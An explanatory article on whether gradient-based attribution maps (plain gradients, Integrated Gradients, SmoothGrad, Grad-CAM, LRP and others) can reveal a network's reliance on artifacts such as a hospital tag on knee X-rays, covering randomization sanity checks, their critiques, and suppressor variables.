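# Can gradient-based feature attributions show whether a neural network uses a real signal or an artifact?

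## What do gradient attributions compute, and what counts as an artifact?

Gradient-based feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks. Each method scores every part of an input, such as every pixel of an X-ray, for its influence on one output. The scores form a map in the shape of the input, called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap, which software usually shows as colours over the image. People use these maps to debug networks and to decide how far to trust a prediction. In medicine, the maps often serve as evidence that a network responds to signs of disease rather than to a scanner mark, a text label or some other by-product of how a hospital makes its images.

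In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical engineer who receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays, which a hospital is about to start using. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag, a bit of text in the image. Test accuracy won't reveal this if the tag appears in the same pattern in the test images as in the training images. If she looked at an attribution map, a bright patch over the tag would make her suspect the tag, and a bright patch over the joint would probably reassure her. Whether either conclusion is justified depends on what the numbers in the map measure and what makes the tag an artifact.

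### From an X-ray to a gradient

The input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, one for the brightness of each pixel. A 224 × 224 greyscale image has 50,176 of them. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

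Attribution methods mostly use the logit, written S(x) from here on. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit to the class probability when they generated images typical of a class, since the probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

The gradient is the list of rates ∂S/∂xᵢ, each measuring how fast the logit S changes when pixel i changes slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes every rate in one backward pass, so a map takes very little compute.

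Simonyan and colleagues justified using these rates as scores by starting from a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. There the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. The plain gradient map therefore gives pixel i the score

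|∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map does not distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it. Other versions keep the sign.

A high score marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the logit a lot. That may differ from how much the pixel contributes to the current logit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes more, supplying $105,000 of the final $115,000. The engineer's question is closer to the one about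 the final sum, because she wants to know how much of a patient's arthritis score comes from the tag and cares little about what a slightly brighter tag would do.

Gradient times input aims at contributions of this kind. It scores pixel i as

xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

which gives exactly the dollar amounts above. The multiplication has a side effect that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out: a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If the encoding sets black to 0, the map for a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. White lettering on an X-ray escapes this problem. A black box that someone has drawn over a patient's name does not.

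### Saturation and the choice of baseline

Both formulas share a deeper weakness, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input (2 × 0) are both 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The function has saturated, which means that small changes in x no longer affect the output despite the feature's large overall effect. An arthritis network's logit could respond to the tag in the same way, rising as the tag becomes legible and then leveling off. Slightly dimming a fully legible tag would then leave the logit unchanged, so the map would be dark there, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the network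 ignores the tag.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the toy network with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which matches the change in the output. In general, the Integrated Gradients scores of all features add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores roughly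 add up to this difference.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among features that work together. Take the output min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with both baselines at 0. Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to x₁, while a rule from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Ancona and colleagues proved a related limit for five methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Unless the model behaves linearly, the scores will wrongly predict the effect of removing at least some groups of features. A map with one number per pixel also cannot represent an interaction between features, such as a network that might respond to the tag only when the bone also looks dense.

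The baseline matters just as much. In the toy example, baseline 0 gives an attribution of 1, baseline 0.5 gives 0.5, and baseline 1 gives 0, all for the same network and the same input. All three are correct, because each compares the input with a different reference. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is usually near zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists alternatives that other researchers have tried, including a blurred copy of the image and random pixel values. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black mark on an X-ray gets an attribution of 0 however heavily the network relies on it.

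### Smoothing and other variants

Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, and they plotted one pixel's rates along a very short path to show such swings. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map each time and averages the results:

(1/n) × [∂S(x + g₁)/∂xᵢ + … + ∂S(x + gₙ)/∂xᵢ]

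where g₁ to gₙ are the noise patterns. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and saw little change beyond 50 samples. "Worked well" means here that the maps looked more coherent to them, because they had no correct map to compare with. They also left open whether the speckle reflects something true about the network. Nor does the averaging cure saturation unless the noise is large. In the toy example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have to fall five standard deviations to get from x = 2 back to the slope, so SmoothGrad gives practically 0.

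Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU unit that was off for the image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it at units where the signal from the layer above is negative. This removes the influences that lower the score and produces crisp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

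Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the logit's gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to 0. The resulting map is coarse because the grids are small. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, each grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A small tag and the bone beside it can fall into the same cell.

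Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the score and distributes it backward one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. This version therefore has the same saturation problem and also gives 0 in the toy example.

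Gradient SHAP uses many baselines, often drawn from the training data. For each one, it picks a random point on the line between the baseline and the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the input and the baseline. It then averages the results. This method is based on expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baselines. If half the baselines in the toy example are 0 and half are 1, the attribution is 0.5. For the same reason, a tag that appears in most of the baseline images will get a low score even if the network relies on it. Gradient SHAP also approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not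 Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) notes that this approximation assumes independent features and roughly linear behaviour between baseline and input. X-rays violate the first assumption because their neighbouring pixels are correlated.

### Real signals, artifacts and shortcuts

A real signal is a feature whose link to the condition should hold wherever doctors use the network, such as a narrowed gap between the bones in knee arthritis. An artifact is a feature that comes from how the data were collected or processed and not from the condition, such as the hospital tag. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of an artifact or some other unstable association, and fails when that association changes. The network's reliance on the tag is how much its predictions change when someone adds or removes the tag. If they stay the same,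 the tag has not caused a shortcut, even if it appears in thousands of images.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates two origins of the associations that shortcuts rely on, using a network that sorts pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. Some associations exist in the world, since waterbirds appear more often in front of water. Others come from sampling, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The hospital tag is like the signature. It could predict arthritis simply because someone gathered the arthritic knees from one hospital and the healthy knees from another. Better sampling would remove the association between the tag and arthritis, but not the one between waterbirds and water.

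A confounder is a variable that influences both an input feature and the label, and so makes the two correlate. Age, for example, makes both arthritis and calcified arteries more common in knee X-rays, though neither condition need cause the other. The calcification is part of the patient's body, so it is not an artifact. A network that diagnosed arthritis from it would still be using a shortcut, because the rule would do badly in a clinic where every patient is old. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut feature itself, a usage that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against.

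The word "spurious", common in this literature, is even more ambiguous. Bell and Wang (2026) report in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the word means non-causal in statistics, but very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed used a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, the tidal range predicts how bright the night will be because the moon's phase affects both. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and could be useful.

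### Three questions about a highlighted feature

A reader could take a bright patch on an attribution map to mean that the feature changes the network's output, that it correlates with the label in the data, or that the disease causes it. Each claim needs different evidence. Testing the first requires altering the feature and running the network again. Testing the second requires only the dataset and its labels, and testing the third requires medical evidence.

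The three questions can have different answers. In a dataset where the tag goes with arthritis, a network may not rely on the tag, so the second answer can be yes while the first is no. The reverse can happen with a suppressor, a feature that has no statistical association with the label but still moves the output because it helps cancel noise in another feature. On the third question, a feature counts as a real signal only if the disease causes it by a route that also holds at other hospitals. If arthritis sends patients to a specialist clinic and the clinic stamps its X-rays, the disease indirectly causes the stamp, but a network that relies on the stamp will fail when the clinic changes it.

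A map can help answer only the first question, because the formulas use the network's output function, the input and, for some methods, a baseline or noise, but not the diagnosis or how the images were collected. The training data affect the map only through the function that training produced. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they have the same gradients everywhere and the same Integrated Gradients maps for the same baseline, even if they were trained on different data.

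Suppose a network's output depends only on the hospital tag in an X-ray. The network works as intended if its task is to sort X-rays by hospital, but it is useless if its task is to diagnose arthritis. The attribution map is identical in both cases. The bright patch over the tag is evidence of a fault only if we know that hospital tags have no bearing on the state of a knee, and this knowledge comes from outside the network. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point when they define a spurious signal, noting that it ultimately takes domain expertise to decide that a feature is spurious.

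### Two kinds of ground truth

The same distinction arises when researchers evaluate attribution maps. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two definitions of a correct explanation. It can identify the features responsible for the label in the data-generating process, or the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. They adopt the second definition, so a correct explanation of a network that relies on an artifact must point to the artifact.

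An attribution map is faithful if it correctly reports what drives the network's output, whether or not that makes medical sense. It is plausible if it matches what an expert expects to see. For the knee network, these two criteria give opposite grades. Suppose radiologists outline the arthritic part of each joint, and a researcher scores maps by their overlap with the outlines. If the network relies on the tag, a map that highlights the tag is faithful but scores low. A map that highlights the joint is plausible and scores high, but it is dangerous because it would lead readers to think the network uses the joint.

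Gradient attributions are not always faithful to the network either. Saturation can make a plain gradient miss a feature that the output depends on, and some methods are even less faithful. Researchers therefore run randomization tests to see whether a map changes at all when they scramble the network's weights or its training labels. Looking at the maps is a poor substitute for these tests. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may follow the network more closely.

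An early medical use of Integrated Gradients shows how the two properties can be hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. In the example they print, the scores are concentrated on a few spots that they confirm are lesions a human can see, which makes the map plausible. Completeness also ties the scores to the network's output, but only to the difference between its outputs for this photograph and for a black image. A doctor would more likely want to know how the grade would differ for the same eye without the lesions, which the map does not show.

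## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Suppose the engineer with the knee X-rays has two networks, A and B, with identical lower layers that respond to bone edges, texture and lettering. A's final layer gives the lettering a large weight and B's gives it a weight of 0, so only A relies on the hospital tag. If a method's maps do not depend on the final layer, they will look the same for A and B, and she cannot use them to tell which network relies on the tag.

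In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one example, they used a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. They made a Guided Backpropagation map for one image, replaced every weight in the network with a random number, and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the randomized network could no longer estimate age.

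### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The weight randomization test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues randomize the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, then recompute the map and measure its similarity to the original. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in all the others, to isolate the layers that a map depends on. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing.

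For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. No rule connects these images to their labels, so the network has to memorize them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network that had the same architecture but was trained on the correct labels. Someone could run the same test on knee X-rays by shuffling the diagnoses. If the maps stayed the same, they could not show how a knee's appearance relates to its diagnosis.

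Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and the choice of measure strongly affects the result. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once on absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. Maps of pure noise scored close to 0 on all of these measures.

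### Results by method

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. The maps from both failed methods did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. After label shuffling, the Guided Backpropagation maps looked different, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer who saw only these maps could easily have found them plausible.

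Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the weight test in *When Explanations Lie* and confirmed the bug. The claim that nothing changes at any depth is therefore too strong, and the bone X-ray example, in which all the weights were random, is suspect. But in the corrected test, Guided Backpropagation maps still stayed identical when only the last layer, the one in which networks A and B differ, was random.

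After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, they could still make out a photographed bird in its Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps. The rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization also stayed high, but with the signs included, it fell to 0 almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the input or its distance from a baseline. Take four pixels of an image with a black background, and compare the gradients of a trained network with gradients drawn at random:

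| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Score | Random gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the software drops the signs of the scores, the two maps rank the pixels in the same order and show the same outline, a bright pixel on a dark background, which comes from the image. If it keeps the signs, which come from the network, every nonzero score has opposite signs in the two maps.

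Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured how much this matters for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. Their paper, *A Note about*, was a reply to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, and with a black baseline they score 0 in every network. Shared zeros alone inflate the rank correlation of absolute scores. Two lists of 784 random positive numbers, one per pixel, already had a rank correlation above 0.8 when half of the positions were 0 in both.

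When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off near 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the digits by unrelated random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the multiplication. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0. The Integrated Gradients scores also added up to less and less as they randomized the network, because the logit was shrinking. This didn't show in the pictures, since software usually stretches each map to the full range of colours.

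In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) checked this directly by leaving the multiplication out of Integrated Gradients and keeping only the averaged gradient. From the third randomized layer of an Inception network onward, the maps without the multiplier looked like noise, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the ordinary version. In a network that classifies text, both versions changed. A word's score there is a sum over many internal numbers, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel, leaving little of the input's structure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier.

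Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, this emphasizes white lettering in the dark margin of an X-ray, so a tag can stand out in an unsigned map even if the average gradient there is no larger than elsewhere. If the signed scores over the tag nearly cancel, the network probably isn't using the tag, despite the bright patch.

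### Why some backward rules lose the last layers

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Sixt and colleagues studied it alongside other methods that replace the gradient's backward pass with their own rules, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Many of these rules pass only positive contributions from one layer down to the next, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends toward a rank-one matrix, so the resulting map barely depends on what the later layers have learned.

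Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its score to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to that unit's neighbour. If the whole score starts on the left unit of the top layer, the left and right shares are 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.5008 and 0.4992 after four. If it starts on the right unit, the shares after four layers are 0.4992 and 0.5008, so opposite starting points produce almost the same map.

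Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any list of scores v that arrives from the later layers,

Cv = (γᵀv) c

Here c is a fixed pattern and γᵀv is a single number, so the later layers can change the strength of the map but not its pattern. Normalization then removes differences in strength. Ordinary gradients also come from a product of matrices, but those matrices have negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues found no such convergence.

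Their measurements on the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 agree with the proof. They fed pairs of random score lists into the top of each network and compared the results lower down. For nearly all of the modified rules, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The maps also barely depended on which class they were meant to explain. For the same photograph, one form of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 images, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps for the correct class and a random class was close to 1 for the methods that converge, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

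The LRP version that equals gradient times input does not have this problem. Neither does DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative influences mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Giving negative contributions a large share in LRP also prevented convergence, but made the maps noisy. Guided Backpropagation is a separate case because it sets negative signals to 0 as it passes them back, so it is not a plain matrix product. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel indicating that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

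Sixt and colleagues concede that losing information about the last layers may not matter much when simple local features are enough for the task, and they give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, not as scores. It also notes that modified rules have helped people detect spurious correlations. This can happen if the lower layers learned to respond to an artifact because it was useful in training. But it doesn't help the engineer tell A from B, because their lower layers are the same.

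### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can by itself make a method fail the test. A correct map for a network trained on MNIST highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The similarity therefore does not show whether the method depends on what the network has learned. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the maps.

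Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they removed the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the cut. For intact digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Plain gradients did the same, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test may be too weak.

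Their evidence consists of example maps they judged by eye, but the confounding argument seems right to me as a criticism of the digit experiments.

Yona and Greenfeld's comparison does not show that Guided Backpropagation works in the case of A and B. Their trained and random networks differ in every layer, so a method that depends only on the lower layers could pass their version of the test.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had developed LRP, discuss two tests that rank attribution methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP do worse than gradient methods in the weight test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method ranked highest, the network's output fell more for Guided Backpropagation and LRP than for plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated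 Gradients. They offer two explanations for the difference.

One is that noise gets a good score. For two matching patches, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so the SSIM is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed random numbers would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with the weights.

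The other explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no top layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups of units are the same size and one has activations at least ten times as large as the other's, then under random weights the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In ResNets, connections that skip layers also carry the signal past the randomized layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of a ResNet, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so the maps should be expected to stay similar too.

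They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but advise against using it to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this advice and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One, the Smooth version, averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This raised the similarity scores of gradient methods considerably and hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods do well on the test. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

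Their Efficient version drops similarity altogether. It computes the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over their range, and measures how much the entropy rises after randomization of the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

This reversed part of the original ranking and put Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed on a pass-or-fail basis, but Hedström and colleagues judge that they all did poorly in absolute terms. The revised tests are not very reliable either. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The Efficient score is also based on a histogram, which doesn't record locations, so the score would be 0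 if randomization moved the bright patch from the joint to the tag and left the histogram unchanged.

Whether a map seems to depend on what the network has learned can vary with the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, full randomization changed which patches one type of map scored highest. The new top tenth overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Judged by cosine similarity, the same map seemed clearly not to depend on learning, because it kept a similarity of 0.963. The map was smooth and had no negative scores, and almost any two such maps would have a high cosine similarity.

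The result also depends on how much of the network is randomized. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. When the classifier and the last block of layers were randomized, SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. When the whole network was randomized, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18. Testing only the fully randomized network would have hidden most of the difference between the two methods.

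### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) studied these questions using 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. They reduced each recording to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat with less noise. For each of nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All 90 networks were accurate, with a mean area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.95 for every class, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then compared 12 attribution methods on ECGs from 250 other patients.

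For most methods, the maps of networks with different starting weights had a mean correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM was lowest at 0.29 and SmoothGrad highest at 0.82. Arends and colleagues count the low values against the methods because they hold that equivalent networks should get equivalent maps. But two networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions. If they rely on different parts of the heartbeat, faithful maps should differ. Either way, a reassuring map from one network is weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on the same data.

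Arends and colleagues ran the weight test on only one network, for atrial fibrillation. Correlations with the original maps fell within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's accuracy. For most methods they ended near 0, but maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation still somewhat resembled the originals when all the weights were random. That similarity cannot come from anything the network learned. SmoothGrad's 0.82 agreement between networks is therefore less impressive, since some of it may come from the shape of the heartbeat.

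The contradiction that Binder and colleagues described also appears in the results of Arends and colleagues. When they altered the 30 per cent of data points that each method ranked highest, altering SmoothGrad's choices lowered the AUROC the most, to about 0.50. Grad-CAM's maps lost nearly all similarity in the weight test, as a good method's should, but altering its top points only lowered the AUROC to 0.92. Someone choosing a method by the weight test alone would have preferred Grad-CAM.

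### Necessary, but far from sufficient

None of the critics dispute that a map must depend on the network's weights, including those of the last layers, to distinguish network A from network B. A map that stays partly similar after some of the weights are randomized does not necessarily fail this requirement, but a map that stays the same when the network's reliance on the tag changes cannot be used to detect that reliance.

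Some medical papers take a pass to show much more than this. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* uses the weight test, alongside deletion tests, to "further validate explanation reliability". Its Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps put 61 per cent of the importance on the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat, which fits clinical expectations. A drop in similarity after randomization shows that the weights affect the maps, but not that the 61 per cent figure is right. The spike is also where the signal is largest, and Arends and colleagues found that multiplying by the input shifts scores towards such prominent deflections.

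A method can also pass the randomization tests and still miss an artifact. Plain gradients pass by most accounts, yet saturation could hide network A's reliance on the tag. The tests would not reveal this because they compare a working network with one whose weights have been scrambled, whereas the engineer has to tell apart two working networks, one that uses the tag and one that uses the joint.

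## Can a feature get high attribution without carrying any signal?

An attribution map can pass the randomization tests, correctly measure how a network's output responds to each pixel, and still give a high score to a feature that has no statistical association with the disease.

Suppose arthritis makes a patch of bone brighter on an X-ray, while the exposure setting shifts the brightness of the whole image. Let the label Y be +1 for arthritis and −1 for a healthy knee, with both equally common. Let S be the shift from the exposure, which is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, independent of Y. The network receives the brightness of the bone, X₁, and the brightness of an empty strip at the edge of the image, X₂:

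X₁ = Y + S

X₂ = S

The bone alone predicts arthritis poorly. In a patient with arthritis, X₁ is negative whenever S is below −1, which happens about 31 per cent of the time, so the sign of X₁ gives the right diagnosis only about 69 per cent of the time. The strip alone can't predict arthritis at all, because sick and healthy patients get the same exposures. But X₁ − X₂ = Y, so a network that subtracts the strip from the bone is always right. The strip is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about arthritis by itself but cancels the noise in the bone.

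The gradient of X₁ − X₂ is (1, −1), so a map of its absolute values gives the bone and the strip equal scores. For a patient with arthritis and S = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives (4, −3). Because the function is linear, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same scores, which add up to the output of 1. The signs don't identify the suppressor either. For another patient with arthritis and S = −3, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the scores are (−2, 3), so the strip looks like evidence for arthritis and the bone like evidence against it.

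Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out a more general case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They assume two features with normally distributed noise, only one of which differs between the classes. The best possible classifier is then linear, and its weights have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor's weight is 0 only if the noise is uncorrelated. In the X-ray example c is 1 and s₁ equals s₂, so the ratio is −1. If c were 0.8 and s₁ were four times s₂, the ratio would be −3.2, and a gradient map would rank the suppressor far above the only informative feature. This is no sign of bad training, since any classifier that ignored the suppressor would make more mistakes.

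*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a suppressor. In it, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model that knows a patient's age can judge better whether a reading is unusual. Age would get a high attribution score, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people. Age is a suppressor here but was a confounder in the earlier knee example, and an attribution score doesn't distinguish the two roles.

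### Is this a failure of the method?

Haufe and colleagues think a feature can get high attribution without carrying any signal. They hold that a method should give a feature a significant score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) all lack this property. In their view, doctors cannot reliably use such methods to check whether a network uses medically sensible features, nor can scientists reliably use them to learn which features are related to a disease.

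They also object to the usual check on maps, which is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how much the network's performance drops. In the X-ray example, setting X₂ to 0 lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent, so a method that highlights the strip does well on this check. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarked images, also concludes that such checks are unsuitable for detecting shortcuts because they give better scores to methods that highlight suppressors.

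But the drop in accuracy is real. The scores (1, −1) are faithful in the sense used in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) because they reflect what the model does, and a map that left the strip dark would be wrong.

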